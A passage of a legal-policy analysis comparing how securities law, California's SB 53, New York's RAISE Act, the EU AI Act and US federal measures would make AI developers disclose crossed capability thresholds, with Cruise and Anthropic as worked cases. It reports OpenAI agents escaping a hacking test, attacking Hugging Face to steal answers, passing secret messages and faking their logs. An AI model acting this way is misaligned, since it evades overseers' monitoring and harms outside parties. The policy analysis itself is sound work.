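| "Level 4" | Meets the engineering standard of that name | Allowed against Cruise and two executives |
| "Safer than a human driver" | Drives more safely than people do (assumed for argument) | Dismissed, because investors gave no figures for human drivers |
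| The car stopped after the impact | The car did not move again | Allowed against Cruise and Vogt |

Investors argued that "fully driverless" meant the cars needed no human help. Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per car, and they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The judge nevertheless sided with Cruise on this phrase because the companies had repeatedly explained that it meant only that nobody sat behind the wheel.

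"Level 4" was different because a body of automotive engineers had defined it. A Level 4 car must do all the driving itself in the conditions it was designed for, and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. Investors alleged that Cruise's cars often stalled in traffic lanes and that remote staff had to take over 2–4% of the time. The judge could compare these allegations with those requirements, and concluded that the cars plausibly didn't meet them.

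Investors can likewise test a developer's statements against a named capability threshold. Suppose a listed developer told investors that none of its models had reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology, but its own trial had shown novices completing a dangerous procedure much more often with a model's help than with the tools available in 2021. Investors could compare the trial results with the threshold's definition and argue that the statement was false. If the developer had said only that it took biological risks seriously, they would have no definition to test that statement against.

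Thresholds are a weaker benchmark than "Level 4", however, because developers write and revise the definitions themselves, while Cruise couldn't change the engineers' standard when its cars fell short. A developer could also state its conclusion as a belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer would therefore be safer saying "we believe the model is below the threshold" than "the model is below the threshold", unless it left out that its own biologists disagreed.

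### Who saw the data

The claims about "Level 4" went ahead against Vogt and Cruise's chief operating officer, Wayne West, because investors could point to the monthly figures both men received on how often remote staff stepped in, and to their briefings on the most serious safety assessments. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received regular updates on the technology, but investors couldn't show that she had seen these details. The judge dismissed the "Level 4" claims against Barra and GM, and in February 2026 dismissed everything that remained against GM and its executives, according to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an account by GM's own lawyers. Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* records that the case was still going at the end of May, when investors asked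 the court to let them sue as a class.

Anthropic's chief executive helps make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold, so he would find it hard to claim he didn't know about the evidence. Google DeepMind's position is more like Cruise's. Its evaluators work for a subsidiary, while investors hold shares in the parent, Alphabet, whose executives may see only summaries. Under the judge's approach, investors would struggle to show scienter at Alphabet unless they could prove that the test results had reached its executives. The approach also gives executives a reason not to read the details. A law could remove that reason by requiring a named executive to sign off on each significant finding.

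### When companies tell regulators one thing and investors another

AI laws will create many more records that people can check a company's public statements against. The lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, expect safety frameworks and incident reports to become benchmarks in lawsuits. In one of their examples, the incident-reporting procedures described in a company's official report cover a single family of models, but its chief executive tells investors that they cover every system its customers build. Investors could use the report to argue that the chief executive had misled them.

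Pao and colleagues say the court in Cruise compared regulatory records with public statements and found them inconsistent. The ruling supports a narrower claim. Cruise didn't dispute that its statements about the accident were misleading. The judge inferred scienter mainly from the law firm's investigation, but she also noted that Cruise had told some regulators the truth while withholding the full video from others, and she saw no legitimate reason for this. Vogt and Cruise argued that they had been focused on investigating the crash and talking to regulators, but that didn't explain why they kept giving journalists an account they knew was misleading.

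A confidential report to an authority would be dated proof of what an AI developer knew. If the company reported on Monday that it couldn't rule out having crossed a threshold, and its chief executive told investors on Tuesday that its models were comfortably within their limits, the report would show that the company already knew it might have crossed one. A duty to report findings would therefore make the existing fraud rules more effective, at least for listed companies.

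Investors might never see the confidential report. Cruise's investors had more evidence than usual because the company had published its law firm's findings and several former employees had agreed to help. The SEC can demand documents before it sues, so it could make better use of such reports if the authority that received them were allowed to share them. If the authority couldn't share them, a developer could give it and investors different accounts with little risk that anyone would compare them.

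### Penalties set against the size of the company

Cruise's penalties from the three authorities totaled $2,112,500. Cruise was worth about $30 billion in February 2021, so the total was about 0.007% of its value then, equivalent to a $7 fine for someone with $100,000. Even if its value had fallen by 90% before it paid, the equivalent fine would have been $70. The company also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist.

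Verizon paid $4.48 billion for Yahoo's business, according to AP's *Ex-Yahoo paying $35M to settle SEC charges*, so the $35 million penalty was 0.8% of the price. Investors got $80 million by suing separately, Davis Polk reported. But when a company pays such a settlement, much of the cost falls on its current shareholders, who may not have known that anything was withheld, while the managers who withheld it often pay little or nothing.

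A $35 million penalty would be small for the largest AI developers. Anthropic expected revenue of about $120 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, so it would take in that much in about seven hours. A fine of 0.8% of its $965 billion valuation would be about $7.5 billion.

Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how likely anyone is to find out. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue expects that reporting a finding would delay a release and cost it a tenth of a month's revenue, or about $360 million. If it sees a one-in-five chance of discovery, a fine would have to exceed this amount to make hiding the finding unprofitable:

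$360 million ÷ 0.2 = $1.8 billion

At a one-in-twenty chance, the fine would have to exceed $7.2 billion. The chance may be even lower for a test result that only a few employees know about. SEC actions against listed companies also fell significantly in the 2025 fiscal year, according to findings by the consultancy Cornerstone Research cited in Jenkins (2025).

Companies may fear other consequences more than fines. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM's shares fell by about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3% on the three occasions when investors say the truth came out. Investors alleged that these falls wiped billions of dollars off GM's value. The falls overstate the loss from concealment, because the accident and the defect were bad news and would have lowered the share price somewhat even if Cruise had been honest from the start. The suspended permits are a more useful precedent. An authority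 that could pause a model's release would threaten a developer with a loss that grew with its revenue, without having to calculate a fine.

Executives also risk their jobs and reputations. Vogt and West left Cruise within weeks of the recall, and investors named them personally in the lawsuit. These personal risks may deter an executive who would be willing to let the company pay $35 million.

### Does liability teach companies to say less?

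The SEC's case against SolarWinds and Brown led industry leaders to fear that the agency would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments, and that security officers at other companies would stop writing down the weaknesses they found, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Brown was a defendant for two years before the SEC dismissed the case. A safety researcher at a listed AI developer might likewise choose to report a worrying result in conversation rather than in writing. This would be worse than silence towards investors, because the company's leaders would have less evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

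Companies may also make their public statements vaguer. Pao and colleagues advise them to use "plain, nontechnical language" because courts are less likely to measure it against an official definition, and note that courts often treat general talk of responsible governance as harmless boasting. This is sensible advice to a client after the "Level 4" ruling, but AI developers who follow it will stop telling investors which thresholds their models have crossed and instead say that they are committed to safety.

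A third response is to bury the news in warnings. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found that 55 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in their annual reports for 2019, using about one AI-related term each on average. In the reports for 2024, 444 companies mentioned it, using an average of 19 terms each, and most of the discussion had moved to the section on risks. Some of this growth is because companies now use AI much more. But when nearly every annual report has a page of AI warnings, a reader can't easily tell which company has a specific reason to worry.

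The SEC usually replies that it punishes only clear failures. When it announced the Yahoo settlement, an enforcement director said, "We do not second-guess good faith exercises of judgment about cyber-incident disclosure." The later case against Brown makes this less reassuring, though the judge in that case protected SolarWinds' honest early account of the attack. Yahoo's conduct is also evidence against the idea that liability causes silence. Yahoo hid its breach before the SEC had ever penalised a listed company for disclosing one late, so fear of such a penalty can't have been the main reason.

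The objection applies much more strongly to liability for misleading statements, which a developer can avoid by saying nothing, than to a duty to report. A law creating this duty could bar the use of researchers' written risk assessments against them personally, unless they had falsified them. It could also protect companies whose early reports turned out to be mistaken. Companies would probably still word their statements to investors carefully, but the authority would receive the technical details.

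### Actions over AI statements in 2026

The SEC has mostly pursued people who exaggerated what their AI could do. Bloomberg Government counted 23 AI-related cases the agency had brought in federal court since 2000. Only three were against listed companies, all of them small, and most of the others involved promotional schemes or share offerings that never took place. A developer that hides a dangerous capability instead makes its model look less capable than it is. Private suits have become more common. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from an implied total of about seven in 2023.

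The SEC may be widening its interest. In October 2026 its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reported that SEC lawyers were looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Such a company could easily be a retailer that falsely claims to use AI.

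The most direct challenges to AI developers over safety in late 2026 rely on state law. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). In the suit, he also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

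Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI didn't discover the July attack until days after it happened. The nonprofits want a court order, not damages.

Neither suit depends on a fall in share price, so both can be brought against OpenAI while it is still private. But both rely heavily on incidents in which AI agents had already got into other people's systems. If a developer finds a dangerous ability in a test and keeps the result to itself, the attorney general has no incident to investigate, and will probably learn of the result only from an employee or because a law requires the developer to report it.

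## What AI laws require now, and when

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require frontier developers to report certain dangers to the state (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the European Union has its own rules. These laws apply to both private and listed companies so, unlike most of the SEC's rules, they cover OpenAI.

Suppose a large developer has a model that only its own staff use. On March 1, 2027, tests suggest that the model could give novices serious help with a biological weapon, and the company can't rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold. On March 29, the company's leaders determine that it has. They don't plan to release the model before the autumn, and it has harmed nobody so far. Whom must the company tell under each law, and by when?

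### California's four reportable incidents

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, includes the legislature's reasons for passing it. One was that the state should be able to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But the law doesn't make the emergence of a capability reportable. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of these events:

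- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

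A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

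The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES takes these reports through a confidential channel, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

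The company in the example has no incident to report on March 1 or March 29. Even if thieves stole the model's weights on March 30, the theft wouldn't become a critical safety incident until it led to a death or injury. That seems far too late for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Legislators reached this result by narrowing the bill to answer its opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes. Legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

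### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. The attack was an early test of the four definitions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report it. Nobody was killed or injured, and the losses were far below $1 billion, so the attack could qualify only as deception.

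Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they cheated on its test, but it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skill, not an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk". Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk a little, and a break-in with limited losses falls far short of 50 deaths.

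State officials also decided that the law didn't apply. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an investigation showing that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This is much stronger evidence of deception than the public had at the time of the hearing.

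An incident can therefore look unreportable for the first 15 days and reportable a month later. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes developers establish complicated facts before they have to report, when reports are supposed to help establish those facts. The state's emergency office defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that the legislature hadn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is reasonable for ordinary break-ins, but less so when a developer's own model carries out the break-in.

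Officials had to rely on other laws to get more information. In an August letter, the attorneys general of fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). In late September, California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The attorneys general could act because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the attack public.

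### What California learns about internal models

SB 53 also requires two kinds of routine disclosure. The first is a transparency report, which a large developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can put this in the model's system card, which developers usually publish anyway. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, and giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count, so the company in the example wouldn't have to publish its report until the autumn.

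The other routine disclosure does cover internal use. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and describes to the emergency office in writing, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If the company in the example sent its last summary on February 15, 2027, the next would be due on May 15, 75 days after the worrying tests. On a six-month schedule, if that counted as reasonable, it would be due on August 15, 167 days after the tests. The law also calls for "written updates, as appropriate". An official could argue that a crossed threshold makes an update appropriate, but the law doesn't set a deadline for one.

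Even then, the summary might not mention the threshold. It has to cover the risk from internal use, which can be small even when the model's abilities are dangerous. The company could conclude that, because its staff are trustworthy and its security is good, a model capable of helping a terrorist poses little risk while only employees can use it. That might be correct, but the state would not know what the company planned to release in the autumn.

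Arnold and Llerena also point out that if a duty to report applies only when a company has made a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to make fewer or less thorough ones. SB 53 reduces this problem somewhat by requiring large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they assess the risks of internal use, and to follow those frameworks.

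The duty to follow the framework could matter more than any of the deadlines. If a developer promises in its framework to tell the government within a week of crossing a threshold, breaking that promise violates SB 53. But developers can avoid this by promising less. They can also revise the framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the company in the example raised its biology threshold on March 15, it would have until April 14 to explain why.

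An employee might tell the state sooner. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing or silencing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they take certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A biologist who ran the March tests could have legal protection for telling the attorney general about a result the company didn't have to report. The biologist might still hesitate, since it could be hard to show that a model kept inside the company posed a specific danger.

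Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter. This would make it harder for executives to say they never saw the evidence, which was how GM's chief executive escaped the "Level 4" claims. Legislators dropped protection for contractors when they narrowed the bill, which leaves a serious gap if a developer hires outside specialists to run its biology tests. Unlike the SEC, California doesn't pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty.

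### How much SB 53 takes from securities law

SB 53 borrows most clearly from securities law in banning developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. SB 53 doesn't define "materially" or specify whose decisions a statement must matter to. A court would probably start with the definition from TSC Industries and ask whether a reasonable person would consider the statement important. It would then have to decide whether that person was a customer, an official or an ordinary Californian.

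The ban exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and reasonable under the circumstances, so honesty alone isn't enough. Suppose a chief executive sincerely believes that none of the company's models is near a threshold, and announces this without asking the staff who run the tests. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to show that the executive was reckless or worse. California's attorney general could simply argue that the statement was unreasonable. The state also doesn't have to connect the statement to a sale of shares, or show that anyone relied on it or lost money.

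A developer that fails to file a required document violates SB 53 even if it has misled nobody. This avoids the problem in *Macquarie*, where investors couldn't sue under Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission. But this duty helps only when a document is due. Between quarterly summaries, the company in the example can lawfully keep quiet about its model, much as a listed company can between periodic reports.

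SB 53 gives companies more freedom to withhold information than the SEC's rules do. A listed company needs the US Attorney General's agreement to delay reporting a cyberattack on Form 8-K. Under SB 53, a developer decides for itself what to remove from the documents it publishes, if the redaction is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years, which an investigator could later use to check what the company knew.

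SB 53 differs most from securities law in whom it protects. Its definition of property damage excludes a fall in the value of shares, so a $100 billion fall in a company's market value wouldn't count towards the $1 billion damage threshold. The reports go to an emergency agency in confidence and are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the agency must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information must be anonymised and aggregated. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so investors and injured members of the public can't collect one under the law.

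The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic expected to bring in about that much revenue every twelve minutes in the second quarter of 2026. If a developer stood to lose $360 million by reporting a finding and had a one-in-five chance of being caught for not reporting it, the expected penalty for a single violation would be at most $200,000, so the fine alone would give it little reason to comply.

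SB 53 is mild partly by design. Its supporters wanted it to produce evidence for later laws without prescribing how companies should manage risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes an approach in which the state relies on companies' expertise but can check their claims. It also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

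### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. The accusation concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated High for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model with that rating, to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

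OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI also said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitutes.

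The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led the field in completing tasks independently. The group also argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint does not appear to have led to a penalty or ruling. OpenAI had openly announced the High rating, and the dispute was about what that rating required it to do. A developer that writes its own rules can write them loosely and decide what they mean after seeing the test results. Courts could discourage this by interpreting unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance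 policies, but no court seems to have done so under SB 53 yet.

It is also hard to tell how well other developers are complying. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### New York's 72 hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws cover the same four critical safety incidents, and Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 does too.

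New York's reporting deadline is shorter, and its starting point is clearer. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Suppose a model causes a fatal accident, and on Tuesday morning engineers find logs that point to the model. The report is due by Friday morning, even if the company's leaders haven't met to discuss the logs. The SEC's rule on "unreasonable delay" is meant to prevent the same kind of delay, but investigators have a more definite date to look for under New York's wording.

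Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The department can make detailed rules, whereas California's legislators removed their attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, private citizens can't sue under the law.

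The company in the example would still have no incident to report. It would have to send New York a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, as in California, but it couldn't switch to a six-month schedule unless New York's office agreed. The office can also pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's provision on sharing mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since the summaries may contain the information about unreleased models that federal security officials most need.

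Large developers must also file a statement with the New York office before they can develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and they must renew it every two years. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The statements give the state a list of developers and contacts, which California's law doesn't provide in the same form, but developers don't have to describe what their models can do.

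### Notice before training ends: the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the earliest notice. Under Articles 51 and 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the condition for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. A model meets the condition if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if the model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

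Developers plan their computing power in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will pass 10^25. In the example, the Commission might have learned of the model months before the March tests, but it would have learned mainly that a very large model was coming. Passing a biology test on March 1 wouldn't start another two-week period, because the company would already have notified the Commission about that model.

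The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds more detail. Signatories send a report on each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put the model on the European market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. Signatories also estimate in their safety frameworks when they will reach the next level of risk. It is unusual to ask companies for a forecast before they find that they have reached that level, though a forecast made last year may be badly out of date.

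The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm and run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt, so the Code covers the theft on March 30 that California's definition leaves out. The Code doesn't treat a dangerous test result as an incident.

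Lawyers can disagree about whether the EU rules apply to a model that stays inside the company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If staff use a model every day to write products, the company could argue that it is no longer a prototype. A company that preferred secrecy could argue that the same model is still a prototype.

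Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine companies that break the rules on general-purpose models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $1.3 billion, more than a thousand times California's highest penalty for one violation. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the rules on general-purpose models.

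Information sent to the European Commission could also reach the US government. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with authorities outside the EU if they have a suitable agreement with them.

### Federal power without a reporting deadline

The US government has no general law requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, but it has shown it can act quickly when it knows about them. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require licensing. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let them return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the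 Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the government had in effect started to license models.

A 19-day withdrawal can cost a developer far more than California's maximum penalty, which gives the government leverage but might also discourage early reports. A company that volunteers a worrying result months before a release has reason to fear that officials will block the release, and without a legal duty to report, it can wait. The public can't easily judge how the arrangement works, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (2026).

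In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed further voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors might well find out about a model like the one in the example, but both deadlines are for setting up oversight. Neither requires a company to tell the government about a finding by a particular date.

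### The deadlines compared

The last column of the table gives the result for the example company, whose model has crossed a threshold but hasn't been released externally.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who is told | Maximum penalty | Does it reveal the crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency office, or a suitable authority within 24 hours | $1 million per violation | No |
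| SB 53, transparency report | Release to third parties | By release | The public | $1 million per violation | Only at release |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Emergency office, in confidence | $1 million per violation | Perhaps, in the next summary |
| RAISE, critical safety incident | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Financial services department, or a suitable authority within 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
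| RAISE, transparency report | Release to third parties | By release | The public | $1 million, then $3 million | Only at release |
| RAISE, internal-use summary | The calendar | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Financial services department, in confidence | $1 million, then $3 million | Perhaps, in the next summary |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk notice | Meeting the condition, or knowing that the model will | Two weeks | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No, though it reveals the model |
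| EU Code, model report | Release in the EU | By release, or 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Fines under the Act | Only at release |
| EU Code, serious incident | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Fines under the Act | No |
| US pre-release access | A planned release | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government | None stated; voluntary | Only if the company takes part |

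None of these rules requires the company to report the crossing promptly. The state summaries come closest, but they could arrive months after the crossing and describe the risk as low.

OpenAI made a voluntary announcement about Astra in August 2026, 27 days before SB 53 required a transparency report on the model. Later that month, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

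## A worked case: Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own research-acceleration threshold. In August it had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but in a private version of the report it had called a higher factor plausible. No AI law set a deadline for telling anyone that the threshold had been met. Most of the dates are public, so we can work out what securities law would have required of a developer in Anthropic's position, and when.

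### Twice the usual pace

Under the version of its policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic meets the research threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the usual rate.

The doubled rate has to be measured against two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without that help. Automated research, rather than hiring or extra computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

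Because progress compounds, doubling its pace means squaring the yearly improvement. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold improvement. A company at double the pace would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. If its computing power still only tripled, its efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

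*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. It estimates that researchers would have to work about four to nine times faster to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times faster to keep it doubled as the easy ideas ran out. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

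The policy doesn't specify how far ahead the company should look when it relies on an expectation. Under a literal reading, a developer that expected to reach double the pace in 2030 would already have met the threshold. In practice, Anthropic's leaders have to decide how near and how likely the doubling must be, and the date of the crossing depends on what they decide.

### The August report in two versions

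Anthropic publishes its view of this threshold in its risk reports. Its February 2026 report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

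The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14 and covered the models in use on July 15. Anthropic's policy allows at most 30 days between those dates, and the company used all 30. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, partly because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its products. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

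METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean about a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold.

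Anthropic's public wording accurately stated its best estimate. However, "less than a factor of 2" could equally describe a factor of 1.2, so a reader could not tell that the company was so close to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also gave them its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

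This was much more access than METR had for another review it published in October, on the risk that Anthropic's models might act against human wishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it didn't remove anything.

On November 5, METR published two documents about research. In the broader one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public case for this rests on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate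 since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

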